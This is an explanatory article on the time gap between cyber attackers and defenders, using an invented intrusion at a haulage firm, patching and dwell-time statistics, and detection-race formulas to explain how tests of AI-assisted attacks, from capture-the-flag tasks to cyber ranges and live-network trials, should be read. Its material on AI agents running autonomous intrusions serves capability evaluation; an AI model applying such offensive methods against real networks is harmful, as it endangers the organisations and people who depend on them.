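# The time asymmetry between cyber attackers and defenders, and how to read tests of AI-assisted attacks

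## How intrusions unfold and how AI attackers are tested

A computer intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's network, usually followed by a search for something worth stealing, altering or disabling. Harder intrusions are slow: *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring method from Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyber attacks, estimates that a complete operation takes weeks or months of an expert's guided effort. Most tests of AI systems on the same kind of work stop after some hours or a fixed amount of computation. If an AI tool fails to break into a defended network in a few hours, that result may not show whether an attacker with months would also fail.

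Part of the answer is the time asymmetry, the difference between the hours an attacker can spend on one target and the hours its defenders can spend on it. An attacker may care about a single machine, while the defenders have to look after all of them. The rest depends on what the test contained and how the testers counted time.

### An intrusion at Marlow Freight

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages and lists what defenders could detect or block at each. The table follows these stages in order through an invented example with made-up dates. An intruder wants the customer contracts of Marlow Freight, a haulage company with 4,000 computers and six security staff.

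| Stage | Day | What the intruder does | What Marlow's defenders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1–40 | Studies the company, its staff and its suppliers | Very little; perhaps odd visits in the website's traffic records |
| Weaponisation | 41–54 | Prepares the attack on machines elsewhere | Nothing at the time; analysts may recognise the handiwork once it arrives |
| Delivery | 55 | Gets the prepared attack to someone at Marlow | A filter may stop it, or an employee may report it |
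| Exploitation | 55 | Gets code to run, through a software flaw or a deceived employee | Monitoring software on the machine may raise an alert |
| Installation | 55 | Leaves software behind in order to come back | Monitoring software or antivirus may notice the change |
| Command and control | 55 | Opens a channel to the machine from outside | Unexpected traffic leaving the network |
| Actions on objectives | 55–76 | Moves to other machines, finds the contracts, copies them | Unusual logins and file access in the logs; contact with a decoy |

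At 9:30 a.m. on day 55, the intruder gains a foothold, the first working access to a machine inside the network. The intruder reaches a second machine five hours later. This interval, from entry to the first move to another machine, is called the breakout time. An analyst notices the activity on day 76, so the dwell time, from entry to detection, is 21 days. Neither figure includes the 54 days before entry, when Marlow's staff had almost no evidence of the attack to look at.

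The intruder has to get through every stage, so defenders can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues argued from this that, contrary to the usual view, such attackers have no inherent advantage. That holds for a single attempt, but a blocked attacker can try again. The unit that matters over months is therefore the campaign, which consists of all of one attacker's attempts on one target, including returns after failure or eviction. Repeated attempts also give defenders information. Lockheed Martin's analysts linked attempts on 3, 4 and 23 March 2009 because the intruder kept reusing parts of the earlier ones, and this reuse helped the analysts block the later ones.

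The third of those attempts used a software flaw that the vendor did not publicly acknowledge until ten days later. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if attackers used the flaw before it was disclosed. Here it was minus ten days, or lower if someone else had used the flaw earlier.

### Monitoring, alerts, containment and patching

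Defenders spend most of their time on things that turn out not to be attacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that endangers, or is about to endanger, information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security rules.

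Monitoring means collecting events and looking for the few that point to an incident. Marlow's machines might record 50 million events a day, too many for six people to read, so software filters them and passes on perhaps 300 alerts. Loosening the filter catches more intruders but produces more false alarms than the staff can handle. An analyst then checks whether an alert reflects a real incident and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no organisation has enough staff to do so. Staff have to rank incidents by what is at stake, and an early alert about one office computer may rank low. If nobody opens that alert for three weeks, Marlow is no better off than if the software had missed the intruder.

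Containment stops an incident from spreading. Staff can disconnect a machine or move it to an isolated network, and software can do some of this automatically. They may also delay containment to learn how far the intruder has got, but this gives the intruder time to reach other systems. Staff then eradicate the intrusion by deleting the intruder's software, disabling the accounts the intruder used and closing the way in. Eradication has to cover every affected machine. If Marlow's staff clean eleven machines and overlook a twelfth, the intruder still has access.

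Patching means installing the vendor's correction for a software flaw. It can close the flaw before anyone uses it or, during recovery, keep the same intruder from returning the same way. It cannot help against a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. At Marlow, the six people who read the alerts would also have to handle recovery.

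### Three uses of AI by an attacker

In the simplest use of AI, a chatbot answers a person's questions and the person carries out every action at the keyboard. Good advice may shorten each task a great deal, but the attack's speed still depends on how fast the person types, how often they get stuck and when they sleep.

An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, points to coding agents that write scripts and also run them on demand, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to run them. Under supervision, an agent does the work while a person watches and corrects it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes this arrangement at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where a tester gives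 the agent hints between actions. He distinguishes this from sessions in which a person attempts the task and only asks the model questions.

In the third use, an agent acts alone. A person still picks the target, writes the instructions and supplies network access, but the agent then works until it finishes, gives up or reaches a limit. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, which makes it hard for an agent to run for days. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by splitting the work into sessions. Their system, ARTEMIS, summarises its progress, clears the accumulated text and resumes from the summary. They left supervised tools out of their comparison, so their scores measure agents acting alone, not what an expert could do with an agent.

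### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and live networks

In a capture-the-flag task, the participant attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can grade the task by comparing strings, but this is crude because a participant who did nine tenths of the work scores the same as one who did none. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, describes the usual remedy, partial credit for reaching set points along the way. Ghanem makes the more basic criticism that these tasks typically run on a handful of small simulated machines, all visible to one another, with few false trails and rarely any realistic monitoring.

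An active defender is a person or program that watches for an intruder and responds during the test. Ordinary capture-the-flag tasks have no active defender, but attack-and-defence contests do, because some participants protect machines while others attack them.

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assume the intruder already has initial access. Such a test leaves out Marlow's first 54 days and starts sometime on the morning of day 55.

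Most ranges also have no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 report on Anthropic's model, notes that the institute's ranges lacked them and had no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) calls such ranges static because nothing changes except in response to the participant. It proposes dynamic ranges, where AI agents strengthen machines, look for the intruder and respond while the attack is under way. Monitoring software that only writes a log for researchers to read afterwards does not count as an active defender, however realistic the log.

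Live-network tests use a network that people depend on. Lin and colleagues sent human professionals and AI agents into the computer science networks of a large university, with about 8,000 machines, under rules that forbade destructive or excessively disruptive actions. While the agents ran, a member of the university's IT department monitored the network for safety, to identify problems with the test rather than to hunt an intruder. Here, a live network counts as having active defenders only if its staff try to find and remove the tester.

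Some exercises fall between the last two types. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. The cloud environment and its defences were real, but the exercise covered only the search for weaknesses, not a whole intrusion. RAND has urged testers to move beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive targets and include active defenders.

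### Four measures of time and effort

"Ten hours" can mean several things in this field, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

Calendar time is all the time that passes, including nights and weekends. The attempt on Marlow took 76 calendar days. Working time counts only the hours a person or program spends working on the target. If the intruder worked for two hours on each of 50 days, the working time would be 100 hours. There is more than one way to measure working time. Lin and colleagues asked their professionals to work for at least ten hours, and separately recorded active time, measured by typing. They let ARTEMIS run for 16 hours and scored the first ten. Because ARTEMIS can run several sub-agents at once, ten hours of elapsed time may include much more than ten hours of agent work.

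Human task time is the time a skilled person would need for a task, regardless of who or what attempts it. It can be taken from records or estimated. Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Yan describes, uses the time in which the first human team solved each one, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. AISI estimates 20 hours for "The Last Ones". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human task time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take ten minutes or a whole day on those tasks, and its horizon does not limit how long it can keep working.

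Language models read and write text as tokens, which are fragments of words. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, used as a measure of computation. AISI plots progress through "The Last Ones" against the number of tokens a model has used, and it allowed 100 million per attempt in its tests of Mythos Preview. Tokens do not convert to hours at a fixed rate. An agent would use up that budget in about 14 hours at 2,000 tokens a second, or in under three hours at 10,000 tokens a second.

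The test window is the limit on an attempt, whether testers set it in hours, steps, turns or tokens. Cybench's standard setting allowed 15 steps, and ExploitGym, another benchmark in Yan's survey, allowed two hours. An attempt that hits the limit before succeeding or reaching a natural end is a censored run. It should be counted separately from an attempt in which the agent wrongly declared itself finished, because nobody knows whether the censored run would have succeeded with a higher limit.

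Statisticians analyse records of this kind with a hazard rate, which is the chance per hour that an event happens if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of detection at Marlow is 2 per cent and 100 intruders are still unnoticed at the start of an hour, the staff will find two of them on average during that hour. The intruder's success also has a hazard rate, and either rate can change from hour to hour as the intruder learns the network and the defenders learn about the intruder.

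## Why attackers can spend longer on a target before entry

A company with ten security analysts, each working an eight-hour shift, has 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes, of analyst time a day. If its monitoring software raises 3,000 alerts a day, the analysts can spend an average of 1.6 minutes on each. An attacker who works full time on this company for four weeks can spend 160 hours on it, and this difference in available time is the time asymmetry.

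Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that businesses receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day. He cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that two thirds of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that read these alerts, cannot keep pace. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. The 3,000 figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the count depends on how a company tunes its filters. If analysts skip half of the alerts, the rest get 3.2 minutes each on average, though analysts dismiss most alerts quickly so that they can spend longer on a few.

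Whether the attacker or the defenders spend longer on a target depends on what counts as the target. In those four weeks the ten analysts work 1,600 hours across the whole company, ten times as many as the attacker. But if the company has 10,000 computers, that comes to less than ten minutes for each, and the attacker may need only one of them. If the attacker's preparations set off five alerts all month, the analysts will have spent about eight minutes on this attacker, probably without connecting the alerts.

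### Choice, preparation, retries and waiting

The attacker chooses the company and the date. The company's analysts don't know when the attack will come, so they cannot save up their hours for it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median organisation in the annual breach study by the American telecoms company Verizon had 16 flaws to patch in 2025 that attackers were already using somewhere, up from 11 the year before. Defenders have to fix all of these flaws on every affected machine, because one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker to get in.

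Much of the attacker's work then happens where the defenders cannot see it, as in the first 54 days at Marlow Freight. The best-known account of how a well-funded attacker uses such time is *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference. Rob Joyce then ran Tailored Access Operations, the hacking arm of the US National Security Agency. He said his teams put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed it and the people who secure it. They learned what was actually running on the network, not just what its owners meant to install. Joyce gave no figure for the hours involved, and his account does not carry over to an ordinary criminal because his unit was one of the best-resourced hacking units in the world.

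Some preparation takes years. According to the SANS Institute, one contributor to XZ Utils, a free software project, spent two years doing legitimate work and winning the maintainers' trust. In February 2024, the contributor added a hidden way into systems that ran the software. No company's analysts could have raised an alert during those two years, because nothing had yet happened on their networks.

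A failed attempt usually loses the attacker some work but doesn't end the campaign. USENIX, the conference's organiser, lists a press report on Joyce's talk with a headline that quotes him as saying "We'll Poke and We'll Poke". If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. For 50 attempts it is 92 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. Two that depend on the same mistake will tend to fail together, and a blocked attempt can teach the defenders what to look for, as it did at Lockheed Martin in 2009. The chance that at least one of 20 similar attempts succeeds is therefore probably well below 64 per cent, though still far above 5 per cent.

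An attacker can also wait for the defenders' position to get worse. A new flaw may turn up in software that the company uses, or a tired employee may approve something they should have refused. Suppose such openings appear at random, four times a year on average, and each lasts ten days. An attacker who tries on one randomly chosen day has about a 10 per cent chance of finding an opening, while one who watches the same company for a whole year has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one appear. A test that lasts one afternoon is like the single-day attempt, however skilled the tester.

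### Time to exploit and time to patch

How long an opening lasts depends partly on how quickly attackers use a new flaw and how quickly companies patch it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the yearly report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates a mean time to exploit of minus seven days. This means that attackers were, on average, using these flaws a week before the vendor released a patch. In 2018, Google's threat analysts measured an average of 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher counts from the release of the patch, whereas time to exploit strictly starts at disclosure, which often but not always happens on the same date.

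The average can fall below zero even when attackers first use most flaws after the patch. If they first use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although a company that patched promptly could have fixed nine of the ten in time. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have used, and it counts only the first use of each flaw. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server that at least two groups used before the patches came out in late July 2025. Three more groups used it afterwards, against organisations that could by then have protected themselves.

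Defenders' patching is usually measured against a list of flaws that attackers have already used, which is kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) finds that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a listed flaw completely, up from 32 days a year earlier. They had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with patching records. It counts instances, meaning one flaw on one system, and finds 35 per cent of them still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw.

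| Measure | Figure for 2025 | When the clock starts | What the sample covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit | −7 days (estimate) | Release of the patch | Flaws that attackers used; Kutscher gives no number | Kutscher |
| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 43 days | Detection of the flaw | CISA-listed flaws at more than 13,000 organisations | Verizon; CyberScoop |
| Median time to close a flaw | 9 days | Detection of the flaw | CISA-listed flaws in Qualys's records | Abbasi |
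| Instances still open after 28 days | 35 per cent | CISA's listing of the flaw | 527 million instances in Qualys's records | Abbasi |

The medians of 9 and 43 days most likely differ because Abbasi's figure describes individual instances, while Verizon's describes how long an organisation takes to deal with all of them. If a company patches 990 machines in nine days and takes until day 43 to patch the other ten, both figures are right. The longer figure matters more for a patient attacker, who can get in through one of the ten machines still unpatched.

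Adding 7 to 43 to get a gap of 50 days would be wrong, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, they cover different sets of flaws, and they are measured from different events. The order of events is more certain than the size of the gap. CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so a company that waits for the listing before patching always patches after at least one attacker has used the flaw. That attacker probably had a different target, but one who already knows which software the company runs, and has been waiting, can act on the day a usable flaw appears.

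*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the security software vendor Sophos, describes one flaw that attackers used within 24 hours of a public demonstration and another that they used within 36 hours. In June 2026 CISA cut its mandatory patching deadline for the highest-risk flaws to three days. A three-day deadline would be a large improvement on 43 days, but it would still be too slow for both of Sophos's examples.

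Abbasi argues that people working by hand have reached a limit and that only automatic patching will close the gap. Qualys sells products for automatic patching, so the conclusion suits its business, but his numbers do fit the claim that manual work has reached a limit. The median time to close a flaw held steady at nine days while the number of instances rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth may reflect a longer CISA list or more machines in Qualys's records, rather than a heavier load on each company. Verizon's median rose from 11 flaws to 16, which suggests that the load on each company also grew, but by much less.

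### How long secret flaws lasted from 2002 to 2016

Fast patching doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A zero-day is a flaw with no public patch, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Data on privately held zero-days are rare, but Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained some for their RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Their collection held 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and came from one private research group, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

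After finding a usable flaw, the group's researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, about 71 per cent took a month or less, and one took 955 days. These times exclude the search for the flaw, which may well take longer.

The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a typical year. An attacker who had spent three weeks making such an exploit could probably keep it for years, and could study a target for months without much fear of losing the exploit.

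Attackers still risked losing a zero-day before they could use it. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted whether it would last one year or ten, and they advised anyone planning an operation around a particular zero-day to think mainly in the short term. Flaws the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

These figures describe one skilled group, stop in March 2016, and predate AI tools that search for flaws. Flaws could stay secret for a much shorter time today if many more people and programs are looking for them. The figures still explain why a state attacker of that period could wait, and why patching alone would not have kept one out.

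### The defenders' years of preparation

The calculations so far count only the hours analysts spend during an attack, but the defenders had already been working on the network for years. Two engineers who spend half their time on design and hardening put in about 5,000 hours over three years, roughly thirty times the attacker's 160. There seems to be little reason to exclude those hours, and including them can give defenders the time advantage before entry.

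Good design also works when nobody knows that an attack has begun. Suppose Marlow's engineers had put the customer contracts on a separate system that ordinary office computers could not reach. The intruder would still have gained a foothold on day 55, but it would have been much less useful. To defend against zero-days, Ablon and Bogart recommend assuming that someone has already got in and building the network to contain the damage. Preparation also gives analysts more time per alert. If the engineers removed enough unneeded software and badly tuned rules to cut 3,000 alerts a day to 1,000, analysts would have 4.8 minutes for each one.

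Defenders' preparation goes out of date as staff leave, suppliers connect new equipment, and people forget about devices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) notes that the devices joining a company's network to the internet are often missing from its inventory and that nobody monitors them. Joyce's claim applies to this situation, because attackers gain by studying the network as it is only where its owners rely on outdated knowledge of it. Owners who keep their knowledge current take away much of what an attacker would have gained from those 160 hours, and owners who change the network may force the attacker to start studying again.

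Keeping up takes a lot of work, though. Abbasi reports that organisations patched 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025 before CISA listed them, 30 per cent more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78 per cent, so the share patched in advance fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent.

### Patient and opportunistic attackers

Most attackers do not spend 160 hours on a company before they get in. Mandiant describes groups that use high-volume, opportunistic methods to gain footholds at many organisations, then sell them or pass them to others. Mandiant does not estimate hours per victim, but as a rough illustration, five people working full time for four weeks have 800 hours. If they target 10,000 companies, they can spend less than five minutes on each, and any company with a security team can spend longer than that on its own defence.

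Such a group concentrates on a flaw or a trick instead of a target. It may spend hundreds of hours preparing one method and then use it on everybody, so it spends very little time on each victim. Patching quickly helps a great deal against this group, because it attacks whichever companies are still vulnerable that week. It will mostly leave a company alone if that company patches in two days. An attacker who wants that company in particular will wait for another opening after the patch closes the first.

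Money explains much of the difference. According to Verizon, 69 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875, so the expected income from a typical victim is about $43,000. If an attacker's time costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), four weeks of work, or 160 hours, cost $16,000. That is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 37 percentage points. For a large company that might pay $5 million, one percentage point would be enough. Criminals therefore have reason to spend weeks only on a few rich targets. If the work cost less, long preparation would be worthwhile against more targets, and Sophos has already found an attacker whose AI agents did weeks of preparatory work in days.

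State attackers also have limited time and resources. RAND's model of a US Marine Corps programme for acquiring cyber weapons took into account each weapon's cost, how long it would take to develop and how long it would remain in operation. A government that wants a document before a negotiation cannot wait two years for an employee to make a mistake, and a team cannot spend the same hours studying two ministries. But unlike a thief, who can move on to another haulage company if the first proves too hard to rob, state attackers often have no substitute for their target. An agency that wants a particular ministry's plans has to break into the systems of that ministry or of someone else who holds copies.

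The asymmetry before entry therefore applies to espionage services, criminals after an unusually large payment, and people who take a job or join a software project to gain access. Estimates of how common these attackers are vary by source. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, using data from a wide range of contributors, including police forces, insurers and law firms. CyberScoop reports that financially motivated criminals were behind 88 per cent of these breaches and state-affiliated espionage was behind the rest. Mandiant counts groups of related attacker activity rather than breaches, and draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. It classed 41 per cent of the groups as financially motivated and 16 per cent as espionage, compared with 55 and 8 per cent a year earlier.

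The mix also varies by industry. In Verizon's figures, espionage was a motive in 21 per cent of breaches in education and 15 per cent in manufacturing, but only 3 per cent in finance and 2 per cent in healthcare. Motive is only a rough guide to patience, since some spies target many organisations at once and some extortionists spend weeks on one company. All these shares also leave out undiscovered intrusions, among which patient attackers are probably over-represented.

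## The race between intruder and defender after entry

Long hours of preparation outside a company's network cost an attacker money but carry little risk. After entry, the intruder works on machines that the company owns and can monitor. Every extra hour inside gives the staff another chance to notice, and if they do, the intruder may lose everything gained from the preparation.

### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

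An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to close them all. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma, and Libicki, Ablon and Webb used the phrase as the title of a RAND report. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, describes a second problem that he calls the intruder's dilemma. Once someone has broken in, the defenders need to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding.

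An intruder is more likely to be noticed the more machines they touch. Suppose each machine gives Marlow Freight's staff a 10 per cent chance of noticing something, independently of the others. The chance that they notice at least once is 10 per cent after one machine, 52 per cent after seven and 88 per cent after twenty. An intruder who has to search the network for the customer contracts therefore runs a higher risk than one who wants only what is on the first machine and can stop there.

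Detection also changes how many hours each side spends. Before detection, Marlow's six security staff may spend a few minutes a month on this intruder. Once they detect the intrusion, they can drop other work and spend a combined 48 hours a day on it, while the intruder spends perhaps eight. The time asymmetry then favours the defenders for as long as they can leave their other work undone.

Bejtlich added that the chance of noticing an intruder depends on what the security team can see, which the team often can't control because other departments own the computers. Mandiant finds that the intruders who stay hidden longest are often on unmonitored devices at the edge of a network. If the staff's chance of noticing an intruder on each of twenty such devices is 0.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the total chance of detection falls from about 88 per cent to about 10 per cent.

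He also conceded that in most organisations an intruder with a foothold quickly takes control of the rest. If so, a sign of the intrusion is little use to defenders unless they notice it and act before the intruder finishes.

### Schwartau's time-based security

Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this into a rule. Let P be the time for which a protection resists an attack, D the time the defenders take to detect the attack, and R the time they take to respond. The protection holds if

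P > D + R

In a later magazine article, Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. An alarm detects a broken window within a second and takes 20 seconds to call the police. The police take 20 seconds to check the call, another 20 to send a car and between one and four minutes to arrive. The thieves plan on two minutes. A safe that takes ten minutes to open would protect the jewels, but a plate-glass window doesn't delay the thieves, so P is zero. The shop is therefore exposed for D + R, which is at least 121 seconds, and its owner has to work out how much a thief can carry off in that time.

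Schwartau set P, the time that protections hold, to zero for computer networks too, because nobody could measure it. In his example, the network detects an attack in ten seconds and notifies someone in two minutes. That person takes five minutes to reach a place where they can act and two more to fix the problem, so the network is exposed for nine minutes and ten seconds. He admitted that five minutes was a generous estimate, to go easy on his audiences, and that notification alone sometimes took 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

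Setting P to zero is too pessimistic when an intruder has a foothold but has not yet found anything valuable. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) defines protection time as the time the attacker needs to carry out the attack successfully. At Marlow, that would be the time the intruder needs to get from the foothold to copying the contracts. It depends partly on the intruder's skill and partly on how well Marlow's engineers separated the contracts from everything else.

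### A race with random detection

Schwartau's rule uses a fixed detection time, but an analyst might notice the same intrusion in ten minutes or in ten weeks. The simplest way to model this variation is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means the chance of detection in the next hour is the same however long the intruder has gone unnoticed. If detection takes m hours on average, the rate is 1/m per hour, and the chance that the intruder is still unnoticed after t hours is exp(−t/m), where exp(x) is about 2.718 raised to the power x.

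Suppose the intruder needs T hours inside the network. The staff need R hours to respond after they notice, and the intruder can keep working during those hours. To win, the intruder therefore has to stay unnoticed only until R hours before the end of the job. This gives

chance of success = exp(−(T − R)/m) if T is greater than R, and 100 per cent otherwise.

If a human intruder needs 20 hours to succeed and staff respond two hours after detection, the intruder has to stay unnoticed for the first 18 hours. If detection takes four hours on average, the chance of success is exp(−18/4), or about 1 per cent. If it takes an average of 240 hours, or ten days, the chance is exp(−18/240), or about 93 per cent.

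Schwartau's rule leads to the same conclusions when applied to the averages, since 20 is more than 4 + 2 and less than 240 + 2. The two methods differ when the sides of his inequality are close. They are equal when m is 18 hours, but the intruder then wins 37 per cent of the time. The figure is below half because, under a constant rate of detection, a few very late detections raise the average, so most detections come sooner than the average.

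| Intruder needs (T) | Mean time to detect (m) | Response (R) | Intruder's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1% |
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 14% |
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 64 hours | 100% |
| 20 hours | 240 hours | 2 hours | 93% |
| 20 hours | 240 hours | none | 92% |
| 40 hours | 240 hours | 2 hours | 85% |

A company that takes ten days to notice an intruder gains almost nothing by responding instantly. Making the intruder's job take longer would help more, and noticing sooner would help most. When detection takes four hours, response speed matters a great deal, and leaving an alert unanswered from Friday to Monday guarantees the intruder's success. AI tools may help intruders by reducing T, the time they need to finish the job.

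The formula also implies that intruders who need longer after entry are less likely to finish. An intruder who needs 160 hours inside the network has only a 52 per cent chance of finishing, even if staff take ten days on average to notice.

### How constant the rates are

The formula assumes that every intruder needs exactly T hours of work, although some will find what they want by luck within hours of starting. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used experiments to study how attackers' successes are distributed over time. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded the students' actions.

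From these records Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that an attack has three phases. While attackers are still learning, they seldom succeed, and mostly by luck when they do. In the standard phase they succeed much more often, and the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so a constant hazard rate fits this phase but not the whole attack. In the innovative phase, when attackers have presumably used up the methods they know and have to invent new ones, Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to become rare again.

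How much this matters depends on how quickly the defenders detect intruders. If the average job still takes 20 hours and the response two, but the intruder succeeds at a constant rate from the first minute, the chance of success against staff who detect intruders in four hours on average rises from 1 to 25 per cent. It rises because some intruders succeed before anyone notices them. If the intruder instead spends ten hours learning, with no chance of success, and then succeeds at a constant rate after another ten hours on average, the chance is 4 per cent. Against staff who take 240 hours on average to detect intruders, all three assumptions give 93 per cent. The 1 per cent in the first example is therefore much more sensitive to these assumptions than the 93 per cent.

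The experiment timed breaches, so it did not test whether the rate of detection is constant. To examine this, Farhang and Grossklags used a public database of disclosed security incidents. Only 150 of the 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average in those incidents, ranging from ten hours to six years.

At a constant rate with that average, defenders would have discovered 10 per cent of intrusions within 20 days and 26 per cent within 60. The actual shares were 23 and 33 per cent. Defenders discovered 35 intrusions in the first 20 days and only 14 in the next 40. One likely reason for this slowdown is that the database mixes noisy intrusions with quiet ones. Defenders find the noisy ones early, so the overall rate of discovery falls even if each undiscovered intrusion has the same chance of being discovered each day as it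 did at the start.

Putting an average into the formula can give a badly wrong result for such a mixture. If half of intruders face a mean detection time of four hours and half face 240, then 47 per cent of them complete a 20-hour job. With m set to the average, 122 hours, the formula gives 86 per cent. The formula should therefore be applied to one kind of intruder and one set of defenders at a time. More elaborate models don't assume a constant rate. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification*, for example, divides an intrusion into phases, lets detection interrupt it along the way and uses a different distribution for the times.

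Data on how long intruders take are much scarcer. Farhang and Grossklags found only five incidents with an exact time from entry to the removal of data, and those times ranged from two days to two months. Four of these incidents also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the intruder removed the data before the intrusion was discovered. A database of this kind will contain few intruders whom the defenders stopped in time, so these four cases can't show how often intruders win the race.

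### Dwell times and breakout times in 2025

The median dwell time Mandiant reported for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, averaged 393 days.

If intruders were detected at a constant rate, a median of 14 days would correspond to a mean of about 485 hours, and an intruder who needed 20 hours would succeed 96 per cent of the time. That success rate is probably too high for companies in general, because a company whose own staff stop an intruder within an hour has little reason to call in Mandiant and so is left out of Mandiant's figures.

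Dwell time can also end without the defenders detecting anything. In 14 per cent of all the cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If a gang locks a company's files after three days and demands money, the dwell time is three days, which looks good in the statistics even though the attack succeeded.

At the other extreme, the data omit intruders whom nobody has found. Mandiant notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so even when an intrusion is found after 393 days, the evidence of how it began may have disappeared ten months earlier.

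Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so the rise doesn't show that defenders got worse. In the same year, the share of organisations that first found the evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

Breakout times are far shorter. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. In one case, data began to leave the network within four minutes of entry. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* gives the earlier averages as 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024. The drop from 48 to 29 minutes is a 40 per cent fall in time, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65 per cent increase in speed.

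CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions, and the company sells products meant to speed up response. The average also leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine, because they have no breakout time. Suppose half of all intruders would take ten minutes to reach a second machine and half would take 90, for an average of 50. If defenders then learn to remove anyone still on the first machine after an hour, only the ten-minute intruders remain in the data, and the average falls to ten minutes although no intruder has become faster. This could explain some of the fall since 2021, but the announcement doesn't give enough information to tell how much.

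Mandiant measures another short interval, between one criminal group entering a network and a second group gaining access. Kutscher puts the median at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original intrusion. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds measure how quickly it gains access, not how soon the damage begins.

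### Why short breakout times and long dwell times can both be true

A single intrusion can have both a short breakout time and a long dwell time, as the one at Marlow did. With a breakout time of 29 minutes and a dwell time of 14 days, an intruder would reach the second machine about one seven-hundredth of the way through the dwell time.

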